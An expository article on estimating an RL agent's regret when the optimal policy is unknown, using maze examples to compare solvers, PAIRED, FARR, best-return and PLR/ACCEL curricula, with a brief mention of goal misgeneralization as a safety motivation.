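# Estimating how far an agent falls short when the best behavior is unknown

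## What falling short means, and why returns alone do not show it

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that work through problems step by step. How good an agent's score is depends on the best score possible in the same situation. A score of 40 points may be the most that a game allows, or less than half of what a strong player gets. The gap between the best possible score and the agent's own is called regret. In most situations of interest, people know the agent's score but not the best possible one, so they can't compute the regret.

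### A mouse in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated mouse that must find a piece of cheese in a maze, an example that is enough to explain the basic terms. The mouse's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its moves. A policy can involve chance, such as turning left at a fork seven times out of ten. An episode is one attempt at the maze, and the *return* is the total reward the mouse collects in it. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and everything else 0, and the episode ends when the mouse eats the cheese or time runs out, so that every return is either 1 or 0. (Many researchers also discount, which means they shrink a reward for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheese on the fifth move yields 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and cheese on the tenth about 0.39. Leaving out discounting simplifies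 the arithmetic without changing the logic.) A *level* is one particular arrangement of walls, cheese and starting point.

The *value* of a policy is its expected return from a given state or level. Suppose a level has a single fork with the cheese at the left end, and no time to turn back after a mistake. A mouse that turns left 70% of the time has a value of 0.7 in this level. Its value becomes 1 after it turns left and 0 after it turns right. We can estimate the 0.7 by watching the mouse and averaging its returns. Over 100 episodes, the average will be within about 0.09 of the true value 95% of the time, and more episodes narrow the margin.

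Running 100 episodes from every state would take too much computation, so a training program usually trains a *critic* alongside the agent, a learned function that predicts the value of the agent's current policy. The *advantage* is the actual return, or the expected return of an action, minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.7 at the fork, turning left has an advantage of +0.3 and turning right has an advantage of −0.7. Weighted by how often the mouse makes each turn, the advantages sum to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

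When the critic is accurate, the advantages always average to zero over the agent's own behavior, however good or bad the agent is, because they measure the agent against its own expected performance. For example, a mouse that always turns right never reaches the cheese a few steps away in the other direction. Its value is 0 and an accurate critic predicts 0, so every advantage it experiences is 0. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem with one popular way of estimating regret from a critic, because the method's targets depend on the agent's current policy, which may be far from the best one.

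### Regret, and the half of it that nobody sees

*Regret* is the best obtainable value in a level minus the value of the agent's policy there. In the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\theta$ for the level and $V$ for value,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where the maximum runs over all possible policies $\pi'$. The mouse that turns left seven times out of ten has a regret of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The mouse that always turns right has a regret of 1. If a wall seals off the cheese, every policy has value 0 and every policy has regret 0 as well, since nobody could have done better.

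*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) explains that most reinforcement learning research uses "regret" to mean the loss an agent accumulates over the whole course of its learning. Here, regret means the gap above, which concerns one fixed policy in one level, with no learning.

The maximum is taken separately for each level, so the agent is compared with a policy suited to that particular maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly assume that the agent sees the whole level, which makes the comparison fair. If the mouse cannot see which end of the fork has the cheese, some regret is unavoidable. A mouse that turns left with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ when the cheese is on the left and $q$ when it is on the right, and one of these is always at least one half.

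Watching the agent for long enough gives the second term of the formula to any accuracy we want. The first term is harder to find. Jiang and colleagues observe that levels differ in the highest return they permit, so nobody can know a level's true regret without an oracle, an outside source for the right answer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the exact computation of regret as generally intractable because the optimal policy for each environment is typically unknown. Even a long record of the agent's behavior need not reveal the first term indirectly, as a short proof shows.

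### Two mazes with identical records

Two mazes have the same starting point and the same walls. In each, a narrow corridor with a bend in it leads off a long hall. The stocked maze has cheese beyond the bend, and the empty maze has no cheese anywhere. The mouse cannot see around the bend, and its policy sends it up and down the hall until time runs out, never into the corridor.

The mouse gets a return of 0 in every episode in both mazes. Its observations, moves and rewards follow the same distribution in both, because the mazes differ only in a place where the mouse never goes. But the best obtainable value is 0 in the empty maze and 1 in the stocked one, so the mouse's regret is 0 in the empty maze and 1 in the stocked one.

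Any procedure that estimates the regret from the record gives the same estimate $x$ in both mazes, because the record is the same. Its error is $|x|$ in the empty maze and $|1-x|$ in the stocked one. These errors add up to at least 1, so the estimate is off by at least one half in at least one of the mazes. If the procedure involves chance, the same bound holds for its average error. The safest estimate is $x = 1/2$, which is off by one half in both mazes.

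This argument holds for any number of episodes and any procedure, however clever. Reading the agent's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its policy, would not help, because the agent is the same in both mazes. The problem remains even if the agent does rather well. If the hall of each maze contains a crumb worth 0.4, the episode ends with the first thing eaten, and the mouse eats the crumb every time, then the regrets are 0 and 0.6, and the unavoidable error is 0.3.

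Even a little exploration can lower this limit a lot, provided it reaches the right corridor. Suppose the mouse enters the corridor in one episode out of a hundred on average, and always finds whatever is there. Its regret in the stocked maze is then 0.99. The probability that it never enters the corridor in 100 episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and in that case the records from the two mazes are again the same. The average error in one of the two mazes is therefore at least ½ × 0.99 × 0.37, or about 0.18. After 500 episodes, this lower bound falls to about 0.003.

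Statisticians would say that the data do not *identify* the regret. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a formal version of the same construction. If the recorded behavior never reaches some state, the data cannot determine the value of any policy that might reach it, such as the best policy for the stocked maze. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study the simpler case of one-step decisions. They split a policy's value into a part that the data cover and a part that they do not, estimate the first, and put bounds on the second. If we know only the lowest and highest possible outcomes, the uncovered part can lie anywhere between them. For the corridor, that range is 0 to 1, as in the two-maze argument.

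### What gets around the limit

Every way around the limit brings in information that the agent's own record lacks. The obvious way is to explore, which here means sending the mouse into the corridor. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) describes a choice among three options in which the recorded data contain only the third. The first option is now the best, and however much old data the learner has, it still needs to try the others. Exploration can be slow, though. In a maze with ten two-way forks in a row, a mouse that turns at random reaches a given end once in 1,024 attempts on average. Exploration can also do harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, mention clinical trials and online education, where a bad experiment harms real patients or students.

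A second agent can do the exploring instead. If it finds the cheese and the first does not, the difference between their returns shows that the first fell short. PAIRED, a training method from 2020, uses this comparison. If both agents fail, the comparison shows much less. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that both agents tend to fail at first on hard but feasible tasks, so the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is large.

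For their mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a solver, a graph algorithm that computes the highest expected return of each level. This is easy when one has the full layout and the rules are simple, but few tasks outside grid worlds come with such a layout.

The last option is to assume something about the environment. If every maze contains cheese that the mouse can reach, the empty maze cannot exist and the regret in the hall must be 1. That conclusion depends on the assumption being true, and some of the test levels in the mouse experiments were unsolvable. Weaker assumptions leave more uncertainty. Khan and colleagues assume that outcomes change only gradually between similar cases, which narrows their interval but does not reduce it to a single value. The faster outcomes are allowed to change, the wider the interval gets.

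A different sort of assumption makes it possible to estimate how well the best policy would do before finding that policy. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (2019) treats one-step decisions in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation and the learner may gather its own data. In some such settings, the learner needs far fewer samples to estimate the best value than to find a policy that achieves it. It could therefore find out early that even the best policy will be mediocre, and stop. But Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that the problem is hard in general even with this linear structure. Their fast estimate, whose sample requirement grows only with the square root of the number of features, needs stronger assumptions.

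### A number, a ranking or a flag

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may need a *number* in units of reward, such as a loss of 0.3 per episode compared with the best possible policy. A program that picks training levels may need only a *ranking* of levels by regret. A safety check may need a yes-or-no *flag* for whether the agent falls badly short in a given level.

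People who compare policies with one another already draw the line between the first two. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with choosing treatment policies in healthcare, asks only that the estimates correlate well with true performance, since the aim is to pick a good candidate. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that deployment may still call for an absolute figure, to judge its cost and danger. The same distinction carries over to levels. Here are four made-up levels and two faulty estimates of the regret in them:

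| Level | True regret | Estimate that is 0.3 too high everywhere | Estimate that misses a corridor in level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The constant bias makes the regret estimates wrong. One of them is 1.2, which is impossible when the most one can win is 1. The ranking is still correct, as it would be under any distortion that keeps larger regrets larger. With the threshold set at 0.5, the biased estimate flags levels 3 and 4, though only level 4 should be flagged. A few levels with known regret would be enough to detect the bias and correct the threshold.

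The other estimate has the smaller average error, 0.225 against 0.3, but it is worse for nearly every purpose. It puts the level with the highest regret in a tie for last place and flags no level. Bias ruins a ranking when it differs from level to level, as it does between the two mazes. Any procedure must give them the same score, so it cannot rank the stocked maze above the empty one except by luck. A procedure that flags the empty maze with probability $a$ also flags the stocked maze with probability $a$, so its false alarm rate and miss rate add up to exactly 1, as they would if it flipped a coin.

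### Why automatic curricula use regret

Much of the work on estimating regret comes from research on training agents on levels that a program chooses or builds. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out that random mazes rarely contain interesting structure, and that a level designer rewarded for making the agent fail can simply wall off the goal. In a test with a simulated one-legged hopper, such a designer could push on the joints with growing force. Once it had full strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training.

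Regret removes the incentive. The designer looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, while the agent tries to make its worst regret as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi;\theta).$$

An impossible maze and a maze the agent has already mastered both have regret 0, so the designer gains only by building levels that can be solved but that the agent does not solve. Dennis and colleagues trace the rule of minimizing the worst regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 for decisions under ignorance. They compare it with maximizing the worst return, using an example in which one policy gets 0 in both of two levels and another gets 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better worst return, 0 instead of −1. But it has a regret of 100 in the first level, while the second policy's regret is never above 1, so the second policy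 is better under Savage's rule. If the designer and agent reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its play alone, the agent's policy minimizes the worst regret, though training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the true regret, but in practice the designer has only an estimate. If the designer assumes that every maze is solvable, the empty maze scores 1, and the designer goes back to building impossible mazes. If the designer instead counts as obtainable only what the agent has already obtained, the stocked maze scores 0, and the agent never gets to practice on it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels.

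The same quantity has attracted interest as a safety tool because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if pursuing an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The mouse can go wrong in the same way if the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. If it then goes to that corner in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, but its record may show only quick walks to the corner and no visit to the corridor where the cheese is.

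## Choosing what the agent is compared with

To estimate the mouse's regret, we need an estimate of the best obtainable value. We get it from a *comparator*, which can be a program that solves the maze exactly, a second agent that trains alongside the first, a new agent that trains only on this maze, or a record of the best return seen there. These options require different amounts of computation, and all except the exact solver tend to make the regret look smaller than it is.

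### Why most comparators underestimate regret

Take any policy $\pi'$ that an agent could actually follow in the level. The best obtainable value is a maximum over all policies, so it is at least as high as the value of $\pi'$. Subtracting the agent's own value from both gives

$$V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \;\le\; G(\pi;\theta).$$

The value of any real policy minus the agent's value is therefore a lower bound on the agent's regret. If a mouse with value 0.7 is compared with one whose value is 0.9, its regret is at least 0.2. If the cheese is always reachable, the best possible value is 1 and the mouse's true regret is 0.3. A comparator that does worse than the agent gives a negative gap, which we can replace with zero because regret is never negative. With several comparators, we can use the one with the highest value and still have a lower bound.

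A large gap between the agent and a better comparator proves that the agent falls short, but a gap of zero could mean either that both are excellent or that both are bad.

Mead and colleagues apply the same logic to the agent's own behavior. In a level without chance events, the agent could repeat the moves it once made up to some point and then carry on as usual, so it could obtain the reward it collected up to that point plus its value from there. The mouse that turns left 70% of the time has a value of 1 once it has turned left, so its regret is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which here is the exact regret. In practice a critic has to estimate these values, and the bound can fail if the critic overestimates the value of some state. If a wall seals off the cheese, and the critic correctly predicts 0 at the start but 0.6 in a promising corridor, the calculation gives a regret of 0.6 when the true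 regret is 0.

Sampling noise can also break the bound, because the bound holds for expected returns and we estimate those from a finite number of episodes. Over ten episodes, the mouse with value 0.7 succeeds five times or fewer about 15% of the time. Its regret against a perfect comparator then appears to be 0.5 or more instead of 0.3. Running more episodes reduces this error, and overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel over many levels.

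Errors don't cancel if we pick the comparator because it did well. Suppose five policies each have a value of 0.7 and each plays ten episodes. The highest of their five averages will be about 0.86 in expectation, so an agent with a value of 0.7 will seem to trail the "best" policy by about 0.16, even though the two are equally good. We can avoid this bias by choosing the comparator on one set of episodes and measuring it on a separate set.

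Using the single best return is even riskier, because it is a safe comparator only if repeating the same moves would bring the same return. Consider two mazes in which a mouse succeeds half the time. In one, it picks a side at random at a fork. In the other, it always walks straight to a door that opens at random in half of all episodes. The best of ten returns is almost certainly 1 in both mazes, so the estimated regret is about 0.5 in each. This estimate is accurate for the fork, where the mouse could always turn the correct way, but too high for the door, where no policy can do better and the true regret is 0.

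### Exact solvers

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) use a solver for their mazes, as in the mouse experiments. The solver finds the shortest path from start to goal and calculates the return from following it. They then subtract the agent's average return from that figure.

The usual reward in these mazes is $1 - 0.9\,M/T$ for reaching the goal on step $M$ with a limit of $T$ steps, and 0 for failing. With a limit of 250 steps, a shortest path of 20 steps earns 0.928. An agent that reaches the goal in half of its attempts, and takes 50 steps when it does, averages ½ × 0.82 = 0.41, so its regret is about 0.52. Most of this regret comes from the failures, and only about 0.05 comes from the detours.

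A solver like this takes little compute, but Beukman and colleagues had no exact method for their simulated walking robots. Each of their levels multiplied the robot's motor commands by fixed factors. For the best return on every level, they used the return of a policy fully trained without any disturbance, reasoning that a policy that knows the factors could cancel them out. If a factor weakens a motor so much that no command can restore its strength, the true best return is lower than the one they used and the estimated regret is too high, but the estimate can also be too low if the trained policy was not the best possible.

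### A second agent: PAIRED

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, replaces the solver with a rival. Dennis and colleagues train three policies together: the *protagonist*, which is the agent of interest; the *antagonist*, which serves as the comparator; and a designer that builds the levels. One round of training goes like this:

1. The designer builds a level. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
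2. Both agents play several episodes in this level.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's mean return from the antagonist's best return. With $M$ episodes each, and $R^A$ and $R^P$ for the returns of the two agents, the estimate is

$$\widehat{G} = \max_i R^A_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R^P_m.$$

4. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three policies learn from the result.

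Using the antagonist's best return captures rare successes. If the antagonist finds the cheese in one episode out of four and the protagonist never does, the estimate is 1, which is the true regret. The difference between their mean returns would be only 0.25. Dennis and colleagues report that using the best return reduced noise and gave the designer more accurate rewards for levels that were hard but solvable. They also found that the agents solved more complex mazes when both learned from the ordinary maze reward and only the designer learned from the estimate, perhaps because each agent's regret depends on the luck of another agent it cannot observe.

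When faster solutions earn more, the designer gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. With the reward formula above, an antagonist that needs 10 steps earns 0.964, and one that needs 100 steps earns 0.64. The designer therefore starts with short routes and moves on to longer ones once the protagonist has learned the short ones. In two difficult human-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never reached it. The estimate therefore doesn't need to be close to the true regret to produce a useful curriculum.

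### What the equilibrium result assumes

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret under two conditions. The three policies must be in equilibrium, and the designer and the antagonist must be a *joint* best response to the protagonist, meaning that they could not gain even by changing together. The pair then acts like a single opponent that finds the level where the protagonist's regret is highest and plays it perfectly.

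The mazes with the hidden corridor show why the joint condition matters. Suppose neither agent ever enters the corridor and the designer always builds the empty maze, so both agents get 0. The antagonist can't gain by exploring the corridor because it is empty, and the designer can't gain by stocking it with cheese because neither agent would go there. The protagonist has nothing to gain either. This is an equilibrium with an estimated regret of 0, although the protagonist's regret in the stocked maze is 1. The designer and the antagonist could gain 1 only by changing together, with the designer adding cheese and the antagonist exploring the corridor.

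Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that if the antagonist stops improving, the designer can no longer push the protagonist to improve.

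### When the second agent lags or makes the same mistakes

The made-up cases below use the difference between the two agents' average returns over many episodes, so that luck has little effect. In each case, the best obtainable value is 1.

| Case | Antagonist's value | Protagonist's value | True regret | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist plays perfectly | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Antagonist lags behind the best | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
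| Antagonist lags behind the protagonist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Neither agent enters the right corridor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A lagging antagonist may catch up with more training. More training is less likely to fix a mistake that both agents share, because they usually have the same design, learn by the same method and practice on the same levels. If both have learned to run to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is, they will both run there when the cheese is somewhere else, and comparing their scores will not reveal the mistake.

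Dennis and colleagues tried a different way of building mazes, in which the designer went through the grid square by square and chose what to put on each. The mazes that agents solved had shortest paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual method. They suspect that an untrained designer working this way mostly produces impossible mazes, in which both agents fail and the estimate gives the designer nothing to learn from.

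One remedy is to let the agents swap roles. Gur and colleagues treat whichever agent does better on a level as the antagonist, and compute

$$\max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P),$$

which is half the absolute difference between the two returns. It is never negative, so it repairs the third case in the table, where it gives 0.15. It is still 0 when both agents fail. Gur and colleagues trained agents to fill in forms and book flights on artificial websites, and their method clearly beat the original PAIRED. It also included a second change, which penalized the designer for complicated websites that the agents could not solve and rewarded it for complicated ones that they could. In the mazes, Dennis and colleagues had found that swapping roles made things worse, and they blamed the loss of a fixed partnership between designer and antagonist. Swapping roles is therefore not a reliable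 fix.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* also bases its criticism on levels where both agents fail, and calls PAIRED's estimate a bad approximation of regret. An antagonist that keeps failing gets no signal to help it improve, so the estimate can stay bad. In one test, a one-legged robot had to recover from a small gap between two platforms. PAIRED did not focus its training on the gap, while the paper's own method eventually spent about a third of its samples there and learned to survive it. The paper attributes the failure of PAIRED and similar methods largely to errors in the regret estimate, though this test shows only where the training effort went. The tasks also suit the criticism well, because every run counts as either safe or unsafe. Where returns record partial progress, two failing agents can still get different returns,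 so the estimate keeps some information.

### A new agent for every level: FARR

A comparator is more likely to master a level if it trains only on that level. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called FARR. The method aims to train an agent that copes with the worst feasible levels, where a level is feasible if some policy can reach a chosen return $\lambda$. To test feasibility, FARR trains a new agent, the evaluator, on each candidate level, and the designer receives a large penalty if the evaluator's return stays below $\lambda$.

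In one test, Lanier and colleagues place the agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal it cannot see. The agent loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, for up to 20 steps, and loses 15 points for stepping into the lava, which ends the episode. The designer may hide the goal in the lava. If it usually does, an agent that searches the platform loses 20 points, so agents learn to jump into the lava at once. With $\lambda = -10$, FARR rules out goals in the lava, and the agent learns to search. Lanier and colleagues also trained an agent to minimize its regret against the same evaluators. Its worst result on the feasible levels was poorer than FARR's. This is unsurprising, because minimizing the worst regret and maximizing the worst return are different aims.

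The evaluator is a real policy, so apart from noise, its average return can only underestimate the best possible return. For FARR, this matters only when the threshold $\lambda$ lies between the two. If the best possible return is 500 and the evaluator reaches 350, the error does no harm with $\lambda = 200$, but with $\lambda = 400$ FARR rejects a feasible level. That level is probably a hard one, because hard levels are where new agents fall short.

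The main drawback is the amount of training required. To check their results on simulated robots, Lanier and colleagues tested 121 combinations of settings with seven training runs each, or 847 runs per robot. Their training method itself added only three levels per round. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, which allowed each evaluator 50,000 training steps, describes a direct trade-off between the quality of the estimates and the number of levels. Three million steps would train 60 such evaluators, or six with ten times the training. More steps may not be enough, because some levels are learnable only after practice on easier ones, and an evaluator trained on a single level never gets this practice.

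### The best return seen so far

The comparator that takes the least computation is the highest return recorded on the level, which the MaxMC score uses. Mead and colleagues note that it approaches the best obtainable return only after enough attempts. If an agent solves a level 5% of the time, the probability that its best return is still 0 after ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. After 60 attempts, the probability is about 0.05. If an agent never tries the correct corridor, its best return stays at 0.

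A single success is sometimes enough to establish the best possible value. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, the levels contain no chance events and the only aim is to stay safe. One safe run on a level therefore proves that the level is solvable, and its best value is known exactly because no run can do better. An unsafe run doesn't prove that a level is unsolvable, because a better policy might have stayed safe. For its final evaluation, the paper counts a level as solvable if any tested method ever stayed safe on it. Pooling attempts helps because different methods are less likely to fail on the same solvable levels.

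### What the comparator knows

So far, the best policy for a level has been one that knows the level. A mouse that cannot see where the cheese is may be unable to match that policy. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze, where the agent walks up to a junction and cannot see whether the goal is at the left or right end. The correct turn earns +1, the wrong one earns −1, and the episode ends.

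As at the mouse's fork, the agent does best in the worst case by picking a side at random. It then averages 0, while a policy that knows the level gets 1, so its regret is 1 wherever the goal is. This is *irreducible regret*, which training cannot remove.

The alternative is to compare the agent with the best policy that has only the agent's information. Which policy is best depends on how common each level is. If the goal is on the left in 80% of the mazes, the best policy always turns left and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that guesses averages 0. Its average regret against policies that know the level is 1, of which 0.4 is irreducible and 0.6 is a failure to learn. If the goal is equally often on each side, no policy without further information can average more than 0, and the guessing agent's entire regret of 1 is irreducible.

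This comparison makes sense only as an average over levels that look alike. In a maze with the goal on the right, the policy that always turns left gets −1 and the guessing agent averages 0, so the agent seems to beat its comparator by 1. Measuring regret on an individual level requires a comparator that has access to the level's identity, but the result then combines what the agent loses because it lacks that information with what it loses by using the information it has poorly.

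It isn't always obvious whether a comparator knows the level or has to guess as the agent does. FARR's evaluator cannot see the hidden goal, but it trains on a level where the goal never moves, so it can memorize the location and in effect knows the level. PAIRED's antagonist has to guess in the T-maze, just as the protagonist does. Their average returns are the same, so comparing averages would give an estimate of 0. But PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return, which after four guesses is +1 in 15 cases out of 16, so the estimate still includes most of the irreducible regret.

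### Why learning stalls, and a refinement

A designer that seeks the highest regret will keep choosing levels with a lot of irreducible regret. In the example of Beukman and colleagues, the reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so an agent's regret there is also at most 0.9. The T-mazes have a regret of 1. Once the agent has learned to guess in the T-mazes, the designer chooses only those, although the agent may still be bad at ordinary mazes.

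Beukman and colleagues tested this with a standard method that generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them, using exact regret from a solver. Half of the random levels were T-mazes, but the method soon trained the agent on almost nothing else, and the agent did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. It won or lost 1 point when it could see which lever was correct, and 10 points when it could not. Guessing averages about −9.7 points, which leaves a regret of 19.7, while the regret when the correct lever is visible is never above 2. The agent trained almost entirely on levels where it had to guess, and it still chose more or less at random when it could see the correct lever.

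Their refinement, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, works in rounds. The first round finds a policy that minimizes the worst regret. The next round freezes the agent's behavior in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on the levels the designer has settled on. It then minimizes the worst regret on the remaining levels by changing only what the agent does in other situations. This repeats until no levels remain. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy keeps its original worst-case guarantee and that no round raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes while training moves to ordinary mazes, which look different.

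ReMiDi, the practical version, fills one store of high-regret levels and then starts another, which rejects any level that the agent cannot tell apart from one in an earlier store. Agents trained with ReMiDi did better on ordinary mazes and pulled the right lever whenever the answer was visible. In some of the simulated robot levels, the score depended very heavily on an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. On the normal walking task, a four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi averaged 257 points, against −50 with the standard method.

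Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They say such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. Better estimates could therefore make training worse if nothing else changes. The theory also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and the method needs to know which sequences of events are possible in which levels.

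### Which comparator to use

The choice depends mostly on what one can do with the environment.

| Access to the environment | Comparator | Likely error in the regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full layout and simple, known rules | Exact solver | None, but the figure includes irreducible regret |
| A simulator, few levels, plenty of computing power | A new agent for each level, as in FARR | Too low if the new agent needs more training |
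| A simulator and too many levels to train on each | A second agent, as in PAIRED | Too low if it lags or shares mistakes; too high if the best return was luck |
| Only the agent's own attempts | Best return seen | Too low until the agent finds a good route; too high if the return was luck |

Combining comparators is often useful. A second agent can screen thousands of levels for gaps. New agents can then train on a random sample of the levels where it found none, because it would miss any mistakes it shares with the original agent. In small mazes, a solver can show how far the less demanding comparators fall short before anyone relies on them in large mazes. For tasks that people do well, a human expert can replace the solver.

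If the agent cannot see everything that matters, it helps to group the levels that look the same to it and estimate the best average return for each group. If the agent already achieves that average, reducing the remaining regret requires better sensors or more information rather than further training.

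## Scoring levels from the agent's own experience

A program that sifts through many thousands of training levels often has no exact solver and no time to train a second agent. But it can use the agent's critic and the episodes the agent already plays to compute a *regret score*, a number used in place of regret to rank levels, with almost no extra computation. How much harm a wrong score does depends on how the program uses it, so this section begins with the procedures that use the score.

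### Prioritized level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, consider games and simulators that build each level from an identifier, such as a random seed. The program cannot design a level, but it can return to any level whose seed it has kept. Prioritized level replay (PLR) uses this to give the agent more practice on some levels than on others. Each episode goes like this:

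1. The program decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
2. It draws a new level from the generator, or an old one from its store, where levels with high scores come up more often.
3. The agent plays one episode on the level and learns from it.
4. The program computes a score from this one episode and saves it with the level, together with the time.

The draw from the store mixes two distributions:

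$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

The first, $P_S$, depends only on the order of the scores. A level's weight is $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$, where the highest score has rank 1. With four levels and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, so the levels get 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the draws. The 2020 paper used $\beta = 0.1$ for a set of 16 video games. In the four-level example, that value would raise the weights to the tenth power and give the top level 99.9% of the draws.

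The second distribution, $P_C$, helps ensure that the other levels still get replayed. It favors levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because the agent has changed since those levels were scored. Suppose the agent last played the four levels 10, 20, 30 and 40 episodes ago, in order of rank. The lowest-ranked level then gets 40% of $P_C$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, its share of all replays rises from 12% to about 20%.

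Because $P_S$ uses only the order of the scores, errors change what the agent practices only if they differ from level to level.

When the generator can produce unlimited levels, the store has a fixed size. Once the store is full, the program in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) compares each new level with the stored level it is least likely to replay, and replaces the stored level only if the new one has a higher score. A new level therefore has to score well on its first episode, or the program discards it.

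### Learning from replayed levels only

In the original PLR, the agent also learns from the new levels, which are random. Jiang and colleagues removed this step in their 2021 paper. In their robust version, the agent plays a new level once so that the program can score it, but learns only from replays.

Their reason comes from the theory of minimizing the worst regret. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training episodes comes from a curator that always picks the level with the highest regret, and the rest are random. Training on random levels rewards an agent for doing well on average, even where this makes its worst case worse. Jiang and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the agent's worst regret is within $2(B^+-B^-)(1-q)$ of the lowest possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest values a policy can have. If values lie between 0 and 1 and half of the episodes are random, this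 gap is 1, a bound that every agent meets. The gap shrinks to 0 when the agent learns only from replays. Training on less data therefore gives a better guarantee, which they call counterintuitive.

The proof assumes that the curator has access to the true regret. If the curator uses a regret score instead, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the score selects the same levels as the true regret would.

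### ACCEL: editing the levels in the store

PLR can only choose among the levels that a random generator produces. As the agent improves, random levels it can still learn from become rare, especially when there are many ways to build a level. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds new levels from old ones.

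After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it. In the mazes, it adds or removes walls or moves the goal. The agent plays the edited level once without learning, and the level enters the store if its score is high enough. The mazes start as empty rooms and fill up over many rounds of edits. POET, an earlier method that evolved terrain for a simulated walking robot, kept only levels with a return between 50 and 300, a range set by hand. ACCEL uses a regret score instead, so it needs no such range.

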